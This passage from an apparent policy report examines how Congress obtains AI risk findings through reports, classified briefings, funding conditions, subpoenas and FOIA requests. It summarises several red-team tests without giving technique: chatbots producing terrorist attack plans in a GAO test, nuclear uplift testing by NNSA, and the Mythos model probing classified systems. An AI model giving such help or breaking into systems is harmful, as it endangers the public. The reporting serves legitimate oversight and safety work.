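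Annual reports are better suited to questions that take several years of data to answer. If the laboratories gave each year's best models the same test, a committee could see whether scores were rising and how fast. It could also learn whether any developers had refused access, whether testers had enough time and staff, and whether the law still covered the right models. A report that arrived in January 2028 could inform the fiscal 2029 NDAA, which the Armed Services Committees would probably write that spring. But Congress might not finish that act until December 2028, almost two years after the reporting duty became law.

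A notice serves a different purpose and can be much shorter. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Defense Department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, its duration and the system it covers, though the department can add a classified annex. A similar notice about a commercial model could name the model, the kind of risk and what the agency had done, and leave the technical details to a classified annex.

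A committee can't see when a notice is late. It knows when a law took effect, but it may not know that a tester found something on 3 March. The Congressional Research Service made the same point about deadlines that run from an agency's internal actions. A requirement of this kind may also produce no reports if the triggering event never happens, so a lack of reports could mean either that the models are safe or that the agency has not complied. An annual statement of the number of notices sent, even if zero, would give the committee something to check.

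### Evidence on late and missing reports

The best recent evidence is *Defense Management* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. It found that the number of new reporting requirements for the Defense Department rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020. GAO interviewed officials from 11 parts of the department that together handled more than 80 percent of the fiscal 2020 requirements. The review covered only unclassified reports and briefings, so its findings may not apply to classified ones.

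The audit did not produce an on-time rate because the department did not consistently track one. About two-thirds of its active requirements depended on some other event, so they had no specific due date. The records for reports with due dates were also unreliable. The tracking system could show a report as late when Congress had received it on time, because the office in charge had not yet closed the entry.

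GAO identified the department's legislative affairs office as an important source of delay. The office could take three to six months to find new requirements in legislation and assign them to the right part of the department, which could use up the whole period for a report due in 180 days. Many offices looked for their own requirements so they could start sooner, but the legislative affairs office sometimes assigned reports to the wrong people. Officials from one part of the department said they contested 25 to 50 percent of their assignments. An AI finding that involves NNSA, the NSA and a commercial developer could easily cause the same confusion.

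The Armed Services Committees had begun sending the department spreadsheets of its requirements, which GAO expected to shorten this step significantly. The department agreed to set performance goals and collect better data. The audit is more than four years old and does not show how well the changes worked.

The Defense Department usually has 30 days to comment on a draft GAO report. GAO (2025) found that the department's average response time rose by about 23 percent between December 2022 and November 2024. These delays made some of GAO's reports to Congress late. They suggest that the department's internal reviews were getting slower, but they do not show how often its own reports are late.

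In May 2026 Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, accused the Pentagon of refusing to follow laws that require reports within a set number of days, according to Raw Story's *Dem blasts Pentagon during Hegseth hearing*. He said Republicans had the same trouble getting information. Reed is well placed to know, but he is a political opponent of the Defense Secretary, and the article does not list the missing reports.

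No comparable public figure is known for the Energy Department or the intelligence agencies, which would write many of the reports on weapons risk. The Defense Department's record suggests that delays are common enough for Congress to plan for them, but it does not provide a percentage that can be applied to NNSA.

### AI reports already due

The fiscal 2026 NDAA required the Defense Department to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to Basumallik and colleagues, no public materials as of 30 June showed whether the department had done so or whether the committee had met. The department did not have to announce either, so the lack of public materials is only weak evidence that it missed the deadline. The committee's report is not yet due.

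Other AI deadlines have passed. Section 1513's status update was due on 16 June. Section 1534 required a briefing by 1 August on secure computing environments where staff can experiment with AI. Section 1533 requires a briefing within 30 days of certain milestones. The first milestone was to create the model assessment team by 1 June. If the department created the team on that day, it had until 1 July to brief the committees.

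There is no known public confirmation of any of the three. The committees may have received them all, since the update went to Congress rather than to the public and a briefing may leave no published document. Members of those committees can ask. Senator Jim Banks did something similar in March, when he asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the steering committee.

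### Remedies for a missed deadline

A committee usually starts with a call or letter to the agency. If that fails, the chair can call the responsible official to a hearing and ask for a delivery date on the record. Public embarrassment can work well on an official who has simply neglected a report, but less well on one who believes the report should stay secret, because members cannot discuss classified findings in an open hearing.

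Congress can also withhold money until a report arrives. The fiscal 2026 NDAA tied part of Hegseth's travel budget to the delivery of unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. The Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes* reported that three-quarters of the budget depended on compliance, but Military Times reported that the bill would withhold one-quarter. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed limiting Hegseth to 25 percent of his travel budget until he hands over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, according to The Daily Beast's *Pete Hegseth Humiliated as Senators Threaten to Clip His Wings*. Liccardo's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed the same limit in the House.

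An official's travel budget is a good one to withhold because the official notices the loss and it does little harm to the public. Withholding money from the tests would be a mistake, since the laboratories would have fewer findings to report. Congress has to write a condition on funding into law, so it is slow to use against a report that is already late. An agency can also meet the condition with a thin report unless the law specifies what the report must contain. To check quality, Congress can order GAO to review the report, as it did in 2018 for a transportation security strategy.

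Presidents may also resist such conditions. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) objected to section 3111, which is in the part of the act covering the Energy Department's nuclear programs and concerns how budget requests go to Congress. He wrote that he would interpret the section so that it did not impair his ability to manage the executive branch. A President could use a similar argument against a duty to report AI findings, though Trump's objection did not concern them.

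In the Senate, a member can place a hold on a nominee by threatening to object when leaders try to schedule a quick vote. A senator who wants an overdue NNSA report could hold up an Energy Department nominee until the report arrives. A hold makes the Senate spend more time on a nominee but does not prevent confirmation, and in autumn 2025 the majority began confirming large groups of nominees below Cabinet level in a single vote. House members have no equivalent power because the House does not confirm nominees.

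A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. Congress can use one to get existing test records, but it works poorly for an overdue report that nobody has written. If an official refuses to comply, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department, itself part of the executive branch, decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can instead file a civil suit, but the information may no longer be useful by the time the case ends. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021, after a settlement. By Epoch AI's measure, the lead in AI could change hands about 15 times in a dispute that long.

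### Why courts rarely enforce reporting duties

Some reporting duties are not legally binding. Committees often put them in the reports that accompany bills, and the Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* explains that these do not have the force of law unless a statute incorporates them. Nobody can sue to enforce such a request, but agencies often comply to stay on good terms with the committee.

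Statutory duties are binding, and federal courts can generally order an agency to take a required action it has unlawfully withheld. But whoever sues must show a concrete personal injury. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by six members of Congress because they alleged an injury to Congress as an institution rather than to themselves. A member who did not receive a report would face a similar objection. A chamber, or a committee it authorizes to sue, would have a better case.

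Courts are also reluctant to judge reports meant for Congress. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to review whether the Interior Secretary had complied with a duty to report to Congress, and left that judgment to Congress itself. This approach makes sense for disputes over a report's quality, because Congress knows what it wanted, but it is less persuasive when an agency has sent nothing, because a judge can easily tell whether a deadline has passed.

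An outsider's case would be stronger if the law also required the agency to publish the report, because the agency would then be withholding something the public had a right to see. Even then, a court would probably set a new deadline and let the agency decide what the report says. It would be unlikely to order the release of a classified finding.

### The public register of mandated reports

Since 2023, agencies have had to send the Government Publishing Office (GPO) many of their reports to Congress, which GPO posts on its public website, GovInfo. GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* states that agencies must send each report to GPO between 30 and 60 days after submitting it to Congress. If the Energy Department delivered its first report to Congress on 15 January 2028, the public copy would be due between 14 February and 15 March.

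The register omits some reports. A GPO (2024) guide refers agencies to a White House budget office memorandum on exempt reports. A classified annex cannot go on a public website, and an oral briefing leaves nothing to upload. Most importantly, the register lists the reports that agencies have sent, so it does not flag a report that an agency never wrote. Someone who searches for an AI report and finds nothing cannot tell whether it is late, secret, exempt or still within the 60 days.

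The Clerk of the House publishes an annual list of the reports that agencies owe, although the Congressional Research Service warns that it may be incomplete. Congress.gov records agencies' messages to the House and Senate, and the Library of Congress (2024) recommends searching them for mandated reports. If a report is on the Clerk's list but in neither of the other two places, a journalist or a member has good reason to ask about it. The agency may answer that it sent the report directly to a committee.

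## How classified briefings are given to members and staff

In the AI cases that have become public, Congress received its classified information by briefing. A briefing may leave a committee with only what the people in the room remember, while a report that an agency sends directly to the committee leaves a document in its safe.

To illustrate the steps, suppose NNSA's testers confirm on 3 March 2027 that a commercial model gives substantial help with a nuclear weapon, and that the model's answer is Restricted Data.

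### The request or legal duty

A committee can insist on a briefing that a law requires. Otherwise someone has to request or offer one. If a request is refused, a committee chair can usually issue a subpoena, but a member of the minority cannot. In October 2026 Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing on the President's use of AI chatbots, as FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reported. They set a non-binding deadline of 11 November.

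On 16 November 2026 White House Counsel Will Scharf told agencies to get approval from two White House offices "before any agency personnel may agree to appear before any congressional committee", according to The New Republic's *Trump Team Wants to Censor Officials’ Testimony to Democrats*. The memo set no timetable for approval and gave no guidance on approaching deadlines, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas*. It is unclear whether an informal talk with committee staff counts as appearing before a committee. A memo cannot repeal a statute, so any deadline the law sets for a briefing still applies, but an NNSA scientist waiting for approval from both offices could easily miss it.

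Federal contractors face a similar restriction. An executive order of 20 November requires them to consult the White House about congressional inquiries, and they could lose their contracts if they do not comply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) quotes the order as covering requests about contractors' "communications or work with the executive branch". Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

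A developer that sells software to the Defense Department and lends its models to NNSA would probably have to notify the White House before telling a committee about NNSA's tests. The quoted wording seems to leave the developer free to describe tests it ran by itself. A developer with no federal contracts would have more freedom, although the government might argue that a testing agreement is itself a contract.

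### The choice of audience

Officials can brief a whole chamber, but more often they brief one committee, its chair and senior minority member, or its cleared staff. In extraordinary circumstances, the National Security Act lets the President limit notice of a covert action to the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the leaders of the two intelligence committees. A test of a commercial model is not a covert action, so this provision would not justify telling only those eight about the March finding. Administrations have nevertheless briefed only very small groups on other sensitive subjects.

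Briefers have an obvious reason to give less detail to 100 senators than to two, but a small audience may lack the expertise to question what it hears. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret NSA surveillance program. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney afterwards that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or counsel. A senator briefed on AI test results under the same restriction would have the same problem.

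### Access for members and staff

Members of Congress do not need security clearances. They have access to classified information because of their office, and the National Security Act exempts them from its rules on clearance procedures. If they needed clearances, the executive branch could investigate an elected member and decide that the member was unfit to oversee it. The need-to-know rule still applies to them.

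House rules require each member, before receiving classified information, to swear not to disclose it except as the House or its rules allow. The Senate does not require such an oath of all its members, but a senator who discloses its confidential business can be expelled under its standing rules.

Staff need security clearances, and executive agencies conduct the background investigations. Committees that regularly handle secrets have several cleared aides, but a member's personal office may have only one or two. NSA's cyber tests probably involve "sensitive compartmented information", a category for intelligence sources and methods that requires approval beyond a Top Secret clearance. After a briefing on those tests, a senator from outside the Intelligence and Armed Services Committees might have no aide in the office approved to discuss it.

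In practice, members can receive Restricted Data by virtue of their office, but staff generally also need a clearance from the Energy Department. The department issues Q and L clearances, and an L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential. An aide would need a Q clearance to hear about the March finding because the department would protect it as at least Secret during its classification review.

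Some nuclear weapons information has further controls. The Energy Department sorts this information into numbered categories called Sigmas, and Sigma 20 covers crude or improvised nuclear devices. A finding that a model could help terrorists build such a device might well fall under Sigma 20, and an aide with a Q clearance would still need specific approval to see it.

These rules can keep weapons experts and AI experts out of the same briefing. An Armed Services aide who has followed warhead programs for ten years probably has the right clearance but may not know how to judge a red-team test, while a Science Committee aide may understand AI testing well but have no clearance from the Energy Department. To assess the March finding well, the committees would need both aides at the briefing, or one person with both kinds of knowledge.

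### The secure room, notes and later questions

Officials give highly classified briefings in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built to prevent eavesdropping. Both chambers have SCIFs in the Capitol complex. People leave phones, smartwatches and laptops outside. Notes containing classified information are themselves classified, so members cannot take them back to an ordinary office, and a security officer or the committee must store them. Briefers may forbid notes or collect their slides at the end.

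Details are easy to forget under these conditions. If a briefer says that a model succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts after testers removed its safeguards, a member may remember only that it succeeded "almost every time" and forget the number of trials and, more importantly, that the safeguards had been removed.

Members can recover some of this through written questions. A committee can ask which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they made, and how people did on the same task without the model. If the answers are classified, the agency can send them by courier to a secure office. Members can ask companies to do the same. In March, Senator Warner's office (2026) published a letter asking AI companies which models they had supplied to the Defense Department and at what classification levels, with replies to come "via classified courier, if necessary". In August, the *Senate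 AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Schiff's office, asked the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

Even a briefing required by law can contain very little. In September 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a mandatory classified briefing on the National Defense Strategy. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt" and said Colby had come without a statement, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Senator Mike Rounds, also a Republican, said the committee had not received a report it was owed. A third Republican, Jim Banks, called the session "constructive, substantive" and said it had answered all his questions. The chairman, Roger Wicker, would not discuss it. Criticism from the administration's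 own party is fairly good evidence that the briefing fell short, but nobody outside the room can compare what Colby said with what the law required.

### Which committees would hear a nuclear finding

The Senate AI Working Group, four senators who led the chamber's early work on the subject, wrote that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". The March finding would concern at least ten committees, five in each chamber, but NNSA has an established channel to only some of them.

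| Committees | Interest in the finding | Likely way to learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate Armed Services | NNSA's weapons work | Regular nuclear briefings; the Energy Secretary's general duty to inform |
| House Energy and Commerce; Senate Energy and Natural Resources | The Energy Department | The same general duty, which has no deadline |
| House Science; Senate Commerce | CAISI and its agreements with developers | A request, or a briefing by CAISI if it took part in the test |
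| House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Terrorist use of the model | A request, or a briefing by the Homeland Security Department if NNSA told it |
| House and Senate Intelligence | Foreign use of the model | The duty to report intelligence activities, if the test counts as one |

Two committees can hold a joint briefing on a classified finding, or a chair can invite a colleague from another committee. Both options require someone to know that the finding exists, and the agency can object that the extra people have no need to know.

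A classified briefing may not reach the committee that is writing the relevant law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators included Ted Cruz, chairman of the Commerce Committee, which oversees CAISI's parent department. If NNSA briefed only the Armed Services Committees, the Commerce Committee could write rules for testing without knowing about the most serious result so far. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* says the committees responsible for AI "rarely move together".

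Any committee can use an unclassified report without asking another committee or the agency that wrote it for access. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, GAO secretly tested four widely used chatbots and published such a report, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced a plan for an attack with explosives or on the electrical grid. GAO found that the details were not new but that the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. The tests did not involve nuclear weapons, so GAO did not have to deal with Restricted Data. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans an early hearing on AI risks.

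### The twice-yearly nuclear weapons briefing

Congress already receives regular briefings on nuclear weapons. 10 U.S.C. 492b, *Biannual briefing on nuclear weapons and related activities*, requires six officials to brief the House and Senate Armed Services Committees on or about 1 May and 1 November each year. The briefings cover nuclear weapons policies, operations, technology development, "and other similar topics as requested by such committees". The officials are three assistant secretaries of defense, an NNSA deputy administrator, and two others from the Joint Staff and US Strategic Command. Each may send a senior civil servant instead.

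Under a fixed schedule, members receive briefings without first having to know about a problem and ask about it. The same committees also hear from the same offices every six months, so they can return to an unanswered question.

AI findings would fit this channel only loosely. A test of whether a chatbot could help a terrorist is not clearly about US nuclear weapons policy or technology. The Armed Services Committees could ask for it as a "similar topic", and officials willing to discuss it would have little reason to dispute the wording. Without a request, officials could reasonably leave it out.

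They might also not know the answer. The only NNSA official on the list is the Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs, who is responsible for the warhead stockpile. When NNSA publicly discussed its work with Anthropic in 2025, the head of a different office, which handles counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the agency. The committees would need to ask for someone from that office as well.

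The schedule would work fairly well for the March finding, because the next briefing would come about 59 days later. But a finding confirmed on 3 May might not be presented until November, by which time the developer might have released a newer model. The section also covers only two of the ten committees in the table and does not require a written record.

The briefing requirement ends on 1 January 2028, so only the May and November 2027 briefings remain. If Congress passed a law in January 2027 requiring the first AI report within a year, the briefing requirement could expire just before the report arrived. Congress could extend the requirement and add AI evaluations to the subjects covered and NNSA's counterterrorism office to the briefers, which would be a smaller change than creating a new program.

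### The Senate briefing of July 2023

In June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, announced three briefings on AI for senators only. In his floor speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, he promised the first classified briefing for all senators on AI and national security. It took place on 11 July. All 100 senators were invited (Elkind, 2023), and about 70 attended, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*.

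The briefers included Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the White House science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. Schumer had told senators they would learn how the government used AI for national security and what its adversaries were doing. He called the session a "candid, wake up call".

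The second all-Senate briefing was about governments' use of AI. The briefers could not have described results from NNSA's red-teaming of Claude, which did not begin until April 2024. Nobody has published an account of what senators asked. Schumer's office described the other two sessions in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*. The first covered the state of AI at the time, and the third, planned for 26 July, was to cover its future.

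In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg (2026), who work on AI policy, describe the Senate's private sessions on AI as a serious mistake. They asked Schumer at the time to release the briefing materials and open future meetings, but he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and others. They argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills because the press and public did not understand the proposals.

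Their objection is strongest for the forums, where there was little reason to hide a discussion of elections or privacy, and weaker for a briefing that draws on intelligence. Their explanation for the failed bills is hard to test, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations and many bills that get public hearings also fail.

Congress can hold both private and public sessions on the same subject. Lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive in one private and one public hearing in a single week, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). After a classified AI briefing, a committee could question officials in public about anything that did not depend on classified information.

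### The House sessions of April 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff on 23 April 2026, a date inferred from the first report of them. The briefings were among the first Congress had received from the companies about the cyber threats their new models posed, according to a report relayed by Anews. At the time, Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview because it could exploit security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber to different users in tiers.

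A committee aide called the sessions "proactive engagement" and said they focused on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The sessions also covered a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. No one has publicly explained which information made the sessions classified. A company's own test results do not normally become classified just because an employee describes them in a secure room, so the classified part may have been what the government knew about threats.

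Separate sessions let the committee hear each company without its competitor present and let staff compare the two accounts. But both companies had a commercial interest in how Congress saw their products, and no public evidence shows that CAISI or NSA testers took part in the sessions. Staff who wanted an independent check would have needed a government briefing as well.

### The briefing that Senator Schumer demanded

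On 14 September 2026, Senate Minority Leader Schumer called for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted officials to explain how the administration tested frontier models before release and assessed severe risks. He also asked about keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and about defending hospitals, water systems and other services from cyberattacks that use AI. His statement gave no date for the briefing and named no officials, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

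There was no public report by early December that the briefing had taken place. It may still have happened, since officials do not have to announce a classified session, but most likely the administration had not agreed to one. The 2023 briefing drew press coverage before and after, and a briefing for 100 senators is hard to keep secret. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that the framework Schumer wanted officials to explain was still unreleased in October.

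His request was separate from a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders planned for 16 September. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), Sanders invited outside experts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. These experts could discuss AI risks and the attack, but they could not speak for the administration about its classified evaluations.

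Schumer arranged the 2023 briefing when he was majority leader and his party held the White House. In 2026 he was in the minority under a Republican administration. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, so a new request would come from the majority, but White House lawyers would still decide which officials could attend.

### Senator Warner's remark about Mythos

Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, mentioned a test of Anthropic's Mythos model at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026. According to the Associated Press, he said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

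Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using the model to find flaws in important software. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

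A vulnerability is a flaw, such as a lock that does not close properly. Breaking in means using that flaw to gain unauthorized access. A model that finds a flaw in an hour may need another day to exploit it, or another defense may stop it. Warner described break-ins, while the official described finding flaws, so their accounts differ on the most important point.

The two accounts do not completely contradict each other. The official did not rule out that Mythos broke in later, or that it found flaws in almost every system it examined. Rudd may have used "broke into" loosely, or Warner may have shortened a more careful explanation. Or Warner may have been right, and the official may have wanted to make the result sound less alarming. The official's version is more precise, but it comes from one anonymous person. Warner spoke on the record and named his source, but he was repeating what he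 had been told.

"Almost all" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many systems the testers included. If they chose 10 and the model succeeded against nine, "almost all" would describe the test but not the thousands of classified systems the government runs. Other missing details include whether the model started with an ordinary user's access or source code, and how much its operators helped. An insider's access would make the result less surprising but still worrying, since spies sometimes recruit insiders.

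News outlets filled some of these gaps themselves. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the model had penetrated nearly every system "it was tested against", a sensible reading but narrower than Warner's words. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, citing The Economist, described the systems as the NSA's, though Warner had said only "our classified systems". TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* called Warner "another witness" to what Mythos could do. The Next Web (2026) was more careful, pointing out that the test was not an outside intrusion and that nobody claimed a real system had been compromised.

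On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version of the model. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. No public evidence shows that the test led to the order, though the timing suggests it. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected to the order without knowing what the government had found, arguing that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

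The NSA could have settled some of this by publishing the number of systems it tested and the number Mythos entered. It had good reason not to, because adversaries would learn from the figures how well those systems resist attack. If the agency denied only false claims, its silence on others could reveal that they were true. Members of the Intelligence Committees can ask Rudd for the figures in a secure room, but they may not be free to correct the public account afterwards.

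### The Speech or Debate Clause

Nobody has established that Warner's remark contained classified information, and Rudd could have told him something cleared for public use. If it did, the Speech or Debate Clause in Article I of the Constitution would protect him from prosecution for what he said at the hearing. The clause provides that "for any Speech or Debate in either House", members "shall not be questioned in any other Place". Courts apply it to committee hearings and votes as well as floor speeches, because all are part of legislating.

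The leading case on the Speech or Debate Clause is *Gravel v. United States* (1972). In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a late-night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and placed them in the record. The Supreme Court held that the clause protected him for this. It also protected an aide who helped with the meeting, because a modern senator cannot work without staff. It did not protect Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers as a book.

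In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause also does not protect press releases or newsletters, even if they repeat a protected speech. Warner could therefore rely on the clause for his statement at the hearing, but probably not for repeating it in a television interview. The same distinction should apply to Restricted Data. If a member read a model's answer about weapon design aloud at a hearing, the clause would prevent prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act for doing so, although no court has decided such a case.

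The Speech or Debate Clause protects members from being questioned about their speeches in "any other Place," but their own chamber can still discipline them. The Senate can punish a senator who reveals secrets, and the House can punish a member who breaks the secrecy oath. A committee can also restrict the member's access to its files. The clause does not give members a right to receive information, so an agency that distrusts a committee may share less with it later.

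General Rudd, NNSA scientists, and company engineers have no similar protection, even when they testify at the same hearing. If a senator misstated their classified results in public, they would need permission from whoever controls the information before giving the correct ones.

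## How lawmakers and the public seek findings that are withheld

In the summer of 2026, the White House finished its rules for testing AI models before release but did not publish them. Senators wrote letters about the process, and a nonprofit group sued for the text. By early December there was no public sign that either had succeeded. The rules are seven pages long, and a White House official described them in August as unclassified. Someone seeking a test result, particularly a nuclear one, would face more legal barriers.

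### The framework and the senators' letters

Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to write the voluntary framework that EO 14409 called for. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a 27 July report that the White House had sent a draft to the leading developers and was receiving their comments. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the administration had met the deadline.

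Axios reported some details the next day. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by the group that later sued, summarizes them. According to people briefed on White House meetings, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define advanced capabilities or a threat to national security. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs access, and the company would have to restrict its employees' use of it. If this account is right, the review misses the models that are hardest to recall, because anyone can keep a copy of an open model after its release.

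Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration on 3 August. According to MeriTalk, they wanted to know when and how the government limits access to advanced models. They asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary" within 30 days, by 2 September. They argued mainly that customers who fear a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one instead. A full answer would have explained the government's policy but not necessarily what its testers had found.

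The senators were reacting partly to events in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that lawmakers from both parties demanded the legal basis for that decision. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

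On 6 October, Gold reported another letter, in which two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework. They had reason to ask, because companies had commented on a draft that Congress had not seen. Developers can point out requirements that would not work, but outsiders cannot tell which changes the companies obtained unless they can see the framework from before and after the comments.

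Neither letter has received a public reply. The administration may have answered privately, though in mid-September Senator Schumer was still asking for a briefing on how officials test models.

Agencies can legally ignore letters like these, and senators in the minority cannot issue a subpoena. A little-used 1928 statute (5 U.S.C. § 2954) gives some members a stronger claim. It requires an agency to provide information when any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, request it on a matter within their committee's jurisdiction. Senate Democrats invoked it in July 2025 to seek the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2020 that House members could sue, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members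 dropped their case. From January 2027, Democratic chairs will have the simpler option of subpoenaing the framework.

### The administration's reasons for secrecy

The official who spoke on 3 August gave the best-known explanation, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean that "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Here the official described a choice not to publish, but did not name any harm that publication would cause.

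The White House has also argued that some aspects of the evaluations need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to protect test questions and the threshold for a covered frontier model, but a weaker one for hiding how a company enters the process, how long the review lasts or which law authorizes it.

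Officials appear to have presented an earlier restriction as temporary. In June they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out EO 14409, according to people who spoke to Hindustan Times. If carrying out the order was the only reason for the restriction, that reason became much weaker once the framework was complete.

In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, urged the White House in a letter to release the framework. The White House did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News, which noted that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place. Public knowledge of the reviews can therefore depend on whether companies are willing to talk about them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted its Astra model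 and called the process "productive".

### FOIA's deadlines and exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. It does not require officials to answer questions or write anything new. A requester can ask for a test report but cannot make the agency say whether a model is dangerous.

The agency has 20 working days to decide what it will release, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. A requester with an urgent need can ask for expedited processing, and the agency must rule on that within ten calendar days. If the agency misses a deadline, the requester can go to court.

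In practice, agencies often take much longer. The government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. At that speed, a request about a new AI model would take more than three times as long as the median model stays in the lead.

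FOIA has nine exemptions. Four of them matter most for AI testing.

| Exemption | What it covers | Possible examples in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information that officials have properly classified under an executive order | Test questions, thresholds and results |
| 3 | Information that another statute bars or exempts from release | Restricted Data; cyber threat information from companies |
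| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | Model parameters, safeguards and customer lists |
| 5 | Privileged government communications, including internal advice | Draft assessments and legal opinions |

An agency that withholds part of a record must still release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two. For most exemptions, it may withhold information only if it foresees a specific harm from disclosure, a requirement Congress added in 2016.

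Agencies can use the exemption for internal deliberation to refuse a request that has nothing to do with national security. In November 2022 a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked for the Justice Department's analysis of whether issuing a government digital currency would require new legislation. According to the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026), the department found the documents in 2024 and later refused to release them, citing internal deliberation and legal advice. He sued in 2026, and the case was dismissed that year. An agency could make the same argument to withhold a draft AI assessment that officials were still discussing.

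Congress is in a better position than the public because FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. But the Justice Department applies this provision to committees and treats a request from an individual member much like anyone else's.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

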